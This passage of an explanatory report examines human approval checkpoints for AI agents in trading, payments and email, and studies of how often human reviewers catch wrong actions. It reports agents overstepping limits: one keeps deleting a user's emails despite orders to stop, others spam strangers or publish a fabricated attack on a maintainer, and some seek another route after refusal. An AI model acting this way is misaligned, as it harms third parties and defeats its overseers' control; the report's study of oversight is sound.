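Approval is less consistent for outside agents. When it launched the service in May, Robinhood (2026) promised previews of trades "when appropriate", but a preview counts as a checkpoint only if the order waits for the customer's answer. The comparison site Finder notes that Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers do not have them yet.

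Some of the advertised uses make sense only with approvals off. Robinhood promotes strategies that look for opportunities overnight, but a trade that needed the customer's approval would have to wait until she woke up. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the product before its release, allows automated tasks to run as often as once a minute, or up to 390 times in a normal American trading day, and each run can place more than one trade. Few customers would carefully read hundreds of approval prompts a day.

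Other protections limit the damage or help customers notice it. An agent can trade only in a separate account, and customers can cap the amount it trades at a time. Each trade by a connected agent triggers a notification on the customer's phone (Quartz, 2026), but by then the trade has already happened.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Under the employee agreement, pausing an agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. Robinhood's terms place all the risk of an agent's trades on the customer, though Roberts considers the legal position unclear.

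Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by late September. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure may well include requests for information as well as trades. The Information found that customers were mostly experimenting and that some used the accounts mainly for research. Calculating an average checkpoint count would require Robinhood to publish how many trades went through with approvals on.

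### Purchases with and without the buyer present

Payment agents usually make far fewer transactions than trading agents, so having a person approve each one is more practical. Robinhood lets customers set a spending limit on its credit card for agents and opt in to approving every purchase. Purchases have no human checkpoint unless the customer opts in, whereas trades by Robinhood's built-in agents have one by default.

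A shop that receives an order from an agent cannot see whether anyone approved the purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 to give shops and payment companies evidence of what the buyer authorised. The evidence consists of "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers paying for it.

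AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two modes. Suppose the owner of the online shop wants her agent to buy packing boxes. In "human present" mode, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent finds 500 boxes for $280, and the supplier sends it a signed description of that exact purchase.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the owner and asks her to sign.
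3. The company that holds her payment details checks the signed payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
4. The supplier checks that the signed checkout mandate matches its own description, then takes the payment.

The owner is a human checkpoint because she sees the final items and price, and the purchase cannot proceed without her signature. The protocol also requires the trusted surface to run on predictable code instead of a language model. This reduces the risk that a model will describe the purchase wrongly to her.

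In "human not present" mode, the owner signs an "open" mandate in advance, which might allow the agent to buy up to 500 boxes for no more than $300. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The supplier and the payment company then check the purchase against the limits in the open mandate.

An open mandate of this kind is a standing permission, so the purchase has zero human checkpoints. Software will reject boxes that cost $310, but it will reject boxes of the wrong size only if the owner included the size in her limits. According to AP2, earlier documents call the same two modes an "intent mandate", for conditions set in advance, and a "cart mandate", for approval of one specific cart.

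Unlike the online shop's $50 limit on refunds, mandates also restrict how often the agent can use a permission. Under AP2, an agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule's value depends on whether the supplier or the payment company also checks for repeated use.

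Signed mandates are better evidence for counting checkpoints than most logs. Suppliers and payment companies receive a closed mandate in both modes, and its signature shows whether the final approval came from the user or from the agent's key. An auditor could use these signatures to sort a month of purchases.

In human present mode, however, the party checking the signature can rely on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. If it relies on the list, the signature alone does not prove that the user was asked, so the party must trust the provider to have done so.

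## Email and messaging agents

An ordinary email has no equivalent of a signed mandate. A customer who gets a reply from the online shop cannot tell whether the owner wrote it, approved the agent's draft, or never saw it before the agent sent it.

### From inbox to recipient

A customer emails a shop to say that her lamp arrived broken. The shop's AI agent reads the email, finds the order and drafts a reply offering a replacement. The count of human checkpoints is one if the agent can only save the reply as a draft for the owner to send, or if the software holds each request to send until the owner has seen the text and the recipient and approved it. The count is zero if the agent has standing permission to send.

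A drafts folder is harder to bypass than an approval prompt if the agent's credential doesn't allow sending. An agent that asks for approval can already send messages, so changing one setting lets it send them without a person's review.

The prompt also has to show everything the agent will send. A forwarded email may have one new line above forty old messages, and an owner who sees only the new line doesn't know what she is disclosing.

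There is almost no time to take back a sent message. Some mail programs hold outgoing messages for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel, but after that the sender can only send a correction. Irreversible actions made up under 1% of Anthropic's API sample, and Anthropic gave emailing a customer as an example.

Incoming mail is a risk too, because it can contain instructions that an agent may follow as if its owner had given them.

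### When the recipient is a checkpoint

The customer, like the supplier who was asked for compensation, is a checkpoint only for harms that depend on her acting, so one email can have two counts. Suppose the reply gives her the wrong address for returning the lamp and includes another customer's phone number. If nobody at the shop reviewed it, the count is one for the lost lamp and zero for the disclosure.

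The recipient may be another AI agent, however. Eligible ChatGPT users can set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. If an action in the task needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews the action. A supplier's agent with standing permission to ship goods would not need to pause. The shop's agent could then order 500 boxes by email, and the supplier's agent could ship them without anyone at either company reading the message.

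### Send confirmations in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude and ChatGPT can both send email from a connected account and can ask the user first. The table uses the settings described in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

| | Claude with Gmail | ChatGPT with a connected account |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per email | Approval before each send, reply or forward (the default outside auto mode) | "Always ask" or "Allow read actions" |
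| No checkpoint | Auto mode, unless an automated check flags the email; or permission to send without asking | "Allow all actions", or "Always allow" on an earlier prompt |
| Limits an employer can set | Owners of team and enterprise accounts decide whether members can skip approval | Members of managed workspaces cannot choose "Always allow" for these actions |

Claude's default approval setting depends on the mode. A user who starts in auto mode has no human checkpoint on most emails, and Anthropic warns that the mode's automated check can miss risky actions. When the feature launched in August 2026, 9to5Google noted that with approval off, Claude can send a response "sight-unseen" when asked to reply to an email. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's tools for reading mail run without asking by default, while those for writing and deleting need approval.

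ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting is harder to classify. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, and under this setting ChatGPT may ask for confirmation of a higher-risk action or refuse it. A user who chooses this setting can't be certain that ChatGPT will ask her before sending each email, so a careful rater would record "0 or 1" until someone had tested the setting.

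The approval prompt may also hide the message text until the user clicks to see it. In TechRadar's June 2026 article *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to read the exact email and then "Allow", and the message arrived seconds later. A user could click "Allow" without opening the details. The same reporter got a response from Google's Gemini saying that it could not send messages directly, so at that time the user had to send them.

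ChatGPT's permission to send text messages can apply to a single conversation. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes a choice between "Allow once" and "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option limits who receives the messages but not what they contain. If the approved chat is with the owner's sister, the agent could still send her a customer's details without anyone checking.

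### Deleting and archiving

Archiving an email removes it from the inbox but keeps it in the account. Deleting one usually moves it to a trash folder, where Gmail keeps it for 30 days. Both actions can therefore be undone for much longer than sending can, so an owner could reasonably let an agent archive freely but require approval before it empties the trash.

The window helps only if she notices that something is missing. She can retrieve an archived invoice months later, but she will still owe the late fee.

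Removing an email agent's delete tool does not always make it safer. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how AI agents fail, describes an agent that was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client entirely, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, used OpenClaw, free software that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her posts and her screenshot of the conversation.

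The agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk. In a comment on one command, it wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. It continued, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

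The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The emails may have been recoverable, since the agent's commands moved them to the trash, but Yue did not say in these posts whether she got them back.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the window, the software compresses the earlier text so that the agent can continue. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the compressed text no longer contained her instruction to wait. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, which fits her explanation.

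Yue's approval rule, like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, existed only as text that the model had read, so the rule stopped working when that text was lost. If the software had held every delete command until Yue clicked a button, the deletions would have waited even after the model lost the rule. Without such a hold, the path had zero human checkpoints, even while the agent was behaving well on the test inbox.

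Her messages telling it to stop had the same weakness, because they were also text that the model had to act on. Ending the processes stopped the agent regardless of what the model did. The agent afterwards admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again, but a later compaction could remove that promise too.

The two kinds of rule also need different tests. An instruction to the agent may fail only when the context window fills up, and a trial on a small inbox would not reveal that. To test a software block, a tester can ask the agent to delete one email, refuse the agent's request for approval, and check whether the email is still there.

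Software can restrict sending in a similar way without adding a human checkpoint. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) announced rules that reject an agent's email to a blocked recipient before it leaves Nylas' system. Nylas also advises developers to compare every address with a list of approved recipients in their own code and to reject the whole request if any address fails, which automatically rules out addresses the model invented. Neither measure will catch a harmful email to an approved customer.

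### AI Village, December 2025

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which AI agents with their own computers and Google accounts pursue a shared goal, usually for a week. On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, one of its creators, asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators.

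One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the sequence from the project's data. On Christmas Day at 18:37 UTC, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address. About six minutes later, it reported that it had sent the email.

The agent checked its work by confirming that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the number of emails in the sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. These checks verified that the email had gone out, but nobody had reviewed whether it should. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the thank-you email he received with the single word "Stop."

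The emails were mostly polite, so the harm was the unwanted contact and the time it took up, and it occurred as soon as recipients read them. The risk with an earlier batch was that errors would be published. In two weeks that autumn, four of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, inventing most of the addresses. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and a journalist who checked the facts could have acted as a checkpoint by keeping an error out of print.

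Willison objected more to the lack of human review before sending than to the errors. Reviewing each email would have been feasible, unlike approving each of Knight Capital's trades. At one minute per email, reading all 300 would have taken five hours over two weeks.

Binksmith first responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison initially thought disabling their mail accounts would be better, then noted that agents with free use of a computer and the internet could open a webmail account elsewhere. The instruction also applies to email sent from such an account, but doesn't prevent the agents from sending it.

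The project later added a request tool. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents must now use it before contacting people who have not written to them first. Agents submit the recipient and the content, and staff approve the request only if the message would substantially benefit the recipient. If staff refuse, the software prompts the agent not to send the message.

The staff have the information, time and authority to judge each message, but the software does not block messages they refuse, and an agent could send one without asking. The count is therefore still zero under the four-part test, even if the agents obey every refusal. It would be one only if the software itself sent each email after approval and the agents had no other way of reaching people. That would heavily restrict an experiment meant to find out what agents can do in the real world.

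People's AI agents continue to write to strangers. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes examples that Schneier had received by September.

### The matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The project requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must show they understand the change. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request.

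The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. He was a checkpoint for the code but not for the blog post, since the agent could publish directly on its own website.

The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, could have been a checkpoint. Shambaugh reprints the operator's statement, which says the operator set up the blog to read about the agent's work instead of getting messages from it. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also denied reviewing the post before it went out.

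That denial is hard to verify. The operator is anonymous, and the statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say", which may be missing a "not". Shambaugh found that the agent had been active on the code-sharing site GitHub for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He puts the chance that the agent acted without direction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human posed as an AI at 5%. The most likely count of human checkpoints is zero, but it could be one if the operator read the finished post and let it go out.

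The agent's instruction file contained directions to have strong opinions and not to back down, along with a short section called "The Only Real Rule", which prohibited obnoxious behavior in cruder words. As in Yue's case, no software enforced the rule, but this rule, unlike Yue's, was too vague for software to enforce. Preventing the attack would therefore have required either a person to read posts before publication or an agent that could not publish.

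A blog post is easier to withdraw than an email because its author can take it down. But the agent left this post up even after publishing an apology, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Deleting the post would not have undone its effect on people who had already read it.

Shambaugh worries that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application and that the chatbot might find the post. A person would probably still make the hiring decision, and she would count as a checkpoint before his rejection if she knew what the decision was based on. If she saw only the chatbot's conclusion that he was prejudiced, she would have no reason to look for his side of the story.

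## How often one human check stops a wrong action

A clerk who reads every refund request and a clerk who approves them all by reflex each count as one checkpoint, but they differ in catch rate, the share of wrong actions they stop. In recent experiments on people overseeing AI agents, overall catch rates range from about one in seven to three in five.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

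Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

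Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of those that people refused.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, their habits could explain part of the drop, which otherwise looks like fatigue.

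The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking approve. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The command was also obviously dangerous, unlike the script that deleted 48,000 files while emptying a test folder.

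Anthropic published the experiment when it announced the product change that the experiment supports. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and considers auto mode better than constant approvals. But he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims, especially that auto mode withstands malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

### Why rejection rates are not catch rates

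In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These figures don't show that people are thirteen times better at checking plans, because a rejection rate also depends on how many of the proposals are wrong:

rejection rate = (share of actions that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of right actions refused)

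A developer who approves 97% of prompts could still be checking them very well, although the experiment makes that hard to believe. Suppose she answers 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for wrong actions, and refuses 30. Her rejection rate is 3%, but her catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on how many of the 10 wrong actions are among the 30 she refused. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, for a rejection rate of 1%.

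A user may also reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of something to add. Anthropic takes the 39% as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives less often than a prompt. To find the catch rate, however, someone would have to plant bad plans and count how often people rejected them.

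Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another route after a refusal. A user who objects to the whole idea may therefore have to refuse several versions of it, or may refuse the first and then approve the second without recognising it as the same idea.

Late in a session, the testers refused 5% of dangerous commands. If they refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users do, at 3%, then the danger hardly affected their answers. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic gives no figure for the testers' refusals of harmless commands.

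### Prompts in everyday language

People caught far more wrong actions in a study that described each action in everyday words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond the task.

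One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

The catch rate varied with the action. About 88% of the group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Many people would consider the call helpful, and excluding it from the calculation raises the catch rate to about 68%.

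Neither Yan's participants nor Anthropic's testers had anything real at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain why the testers did so much worse. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, answered only 18 prompts, and saw a wrong action in more than a third of them. Any of these differences could have helped them, and comparing the two studies can't show which mattered most.

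### Defects that pass the tests

A wrong action is harder to catch when the available evidence suggests that everything is fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six tasks, writing small Python functions with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail; and in two, it had a "silent" defect that broke one of the task's requirements but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

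The participants decided when each piece of code was ready to hand over, much like a reviewer approving a pull request. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The success rate ranged from 75% on a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, to 8% on a timetable task, where it wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes, so asking reviewers if they are sure would reveal little about whether they have missed something.

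Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five cases, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer who only had to reject the code, not repair it, would need to reach the fourth stage, which participants did in at least 42% of cases.

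There is no comparable catch rate for the visible defects. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified them, but they could not hand over code until it passed the tests, so the software would have stopped even a participant who noticed nothing.

The tasks were short, and most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Professional reviewers might do better on a product they know well, though they also have to read much longer changes.

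### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

A website can also mislead an agent into a wrong action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. The researchers counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

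Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. On average, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent.

Much of the credit for the 85% belongs to the agent. In an earlier test without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs unaided. At the other five it stopped and asked the user, and these come closest to testing a human checkpoint:

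| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that appears compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

These five averaged 54% with oversight and 33% alone. Each design's figure comes from only about eleven people, so differences between designs could easily be due to chance.

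Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One participant said that the agent had picked an option and that they had not noticed there were others. Oversight of this kind can stop an agent that behaves oddly but is less likely to catch a bad choice that looks normal.

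Figures from real work are scarce. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analyses errors in three experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents were also checking one another and may have caught some errors before the person could, so the person could have caught a larger share as the only checker.

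### Why people miss wrong actions

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

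When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Many of them evidently could have reached the right answer but were swayed by the wrong suggestion. A permission prompt creates a similar risk, because the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before deciding what she would do herself.

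**Loss of vigilance** is a decline in detection over time. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, when he found that radar operators became less accurate over long periods of monitoring. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and that half of it occurs within the first 15.

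Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. People may become worse at telling a real signal from a false one, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report anything. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to this second change. Either way, the problem is probably worse for monitoring than for checkpoints, because a checkpoint holds the action until someone answers.

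People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates across many kinds of search rise from 10% to 30–40% or more as targets become rare. This happens mainly because searchers become more reluctant to say they have found something. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

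In several tasks, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. A developer gets similar feedback when she approves hundreds of commands and nothing bad happens. Reading a prompt is different from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if it does, laboratory studies may be too optimistic about everyday oversight, because wrong actions are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in the studies. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks had a silent defect.

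**Loss of skill** takes longer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job deprives its operator of practice. The operator is then least prepared in the rare cases when the automation fails and she has to take over. For instance, a shop clerk who no longer assesses refunds herself may forget what a suspicious one looks like.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

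Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other people's research. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can follow, so overseers rely on quick cues such as a fluent explanation or a passed test. They also argue that overseers do less of the underlying work themselves and so lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

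Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals as evidence of success, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people approve. Those plans would make careful checking even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether an action was right.

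One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already running. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but note that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long.

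Usage data suggest a more hopeful interpretation. As described earlier, experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have replaced a tedious check that caught little with watching for moments when they need to intervene.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who said they mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. More interruptions may therefore direct the agent's work better without stopping many more dangerous actions. An interruption also comes too late to stop an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

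Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other checks, and found none. When the agent did ask for approval, these developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The answers are self-reported, so they describe developers' habits and don't measure how often a review catches a wrong action.

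However, the evidence for lasting damage to overseers is also weak. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment occurred within single sessions, so a break might have reversed it. In the programming study, people with more experience with AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching silent defects. The overall catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Suspicion may explain some of that improvement, since one participant said the results made him think there might be a trap.

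The evidence is therefore stronger for short-term fatigue than for long-term loss of skill. To test for loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months, plant errors in the work they review and see whether they caught fewer over time.

### What makes a check better

Participants who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time went on repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer it takes to find a defect. Reviewers need something useful to examine as well as time, and forcing them to wait may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a compulsory delay among several measures that failed to eliminate missed rare targets.

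A visible sign of failure gives a reviewer a place to start looking. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a past failure does not keep people alert for long, and a warning about the action awaiting approval would be more useful.

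Many prompts don't warn the reviewer what a command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. A list of the files about to change would give the reviewer more information to judge by.

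The developers' survey also suggests that concrete evidence helps reviewers. Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. Reading the agent's code carefully made little difference. Of the developers who carefully read most or all of it, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

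Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much each person used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to change behavior.

Skill in the work itself helps more. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience also protected the radiologists to some extent. It therefore makes sense to choose reviewers who know the specific action they are checking. A clerk who handles refunds every day might spot a wrong refund amount but be unable to judge a database command.

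The case for fewer prompts is less straightforward than Anthropic's results suggest. In Yan's experiment, another group of 35 participants first wrote rules for what the assistant could do, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. When asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, so the rules seldom decided in advance whether an action was allowed.

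Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and only actions covered by an "ask" rule produced a prompt. The comparison therefore can't show that writing rules made people careless. And 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Cutting a hundred prompts to ten could still help, particularly if a person is able to judge the ten that remain.

Planting known errors can stop wrong actions from becoming so rare that checkers miss them. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers, and telling the students afterwards whether they had been right, improved detection in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the planted trials had contained it.

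Airports already test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar test for people who oversee agents. The online shop could add false refunds to the clerk's queue and use software to block their payment even if she approves them. The shop could then measure its own clerk's catch rate instead of relying on one from a laboratory. It would need to vary the errors, since practice at spotting wrong amounts might not help her notice a refund going to the wrong account.

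## Combining several checks and choosing where to place them

A clerk who stops 80% of wrong refunds still lets one in five through. The online shop could ask a supervisor to check the same refunds, but how many more errors she catches depends on how many the clerk missed and on whether the two tend to miss the same ones.

### What a second check saves

The expected harm from an agent's actions is roughly a product of five numbers:

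expected harm = actions × error rate × joint miss rate × loss × share not reversed

The formula is a standard expected-value calculation. The joint miss rate is the share of wrong actions that get past every check. The loss is the average harm from a wrong action that nobody undoes, and the last term is the share of wrong actions that nobody undoes within the reversal window.

Suppose the shop's agent requests 1,200 large refunds a year, averaging $400. If 5% of them are wrong and the shop recovers half of the wrong payments, the expected loss with no checks is 1,200 × 0.05 × 1 × $400 × 0.5 = $12,000 a year. The clerk misses 20% of the wrong requests, so her check reduces the expected loss to $2,400 and saves $9,600 a year.

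If the supervisor also misses 20% of errors, independently of the clerk, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the loss falls to $480. She saves $1,920, a fifth of what the clerk saves, because the clerk has already stopped most of the errors. In general, an independent second check with the same miss rate k saves k times as much as the first. The second check therefore saves more relative to the first when both are poor, although two poor checks let far more errors through than two good ones.

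The formula does not account for reviewers refusing correct actions. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed everything refused about 6% of the actions their task required. If two such reviewers each had to approve every action and made these mistakes independently, they would block nearly 12% of the required actions.

It also assumes that the five numbers don't affect each other. A clerk may prepare refunds less carefully when she knows a supervisor will review them, which would raise the error rate or her own miss rate. If reviewers notice large errors more easily than small ones, the average loss from the errors they miss will be below $400.

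### The THERP equations

Engineers in the nuclear industry have had to estimate joint failures for decades, because a reactor's safety can depend on several people not making the same mistake. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook dates from 1983. THERP sorts the dependence between two human tasks into five levels, each with an equation for how often the second task fails when the first fails. The table applies these equations to the clerk and the supervisor, with k = 0.2.

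| Dependence | Equation for the supervisor's miss rate after the clerk misses | Result | Joint miss rate | Shop's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% | $480 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | $576 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% | $754 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12% | $1,440 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | $2,400 |

With high dependence, the supervisor saves $960 a year, half what she would save if she were independent. With complete dependence, she saves nothing, although the shop still pays for her time and the checkpoint count is still two.

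All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. On one reading, the supervisor repeats the clerk's failure in a fraction a of cases and performs as usual in the rest. At the five levels, a equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

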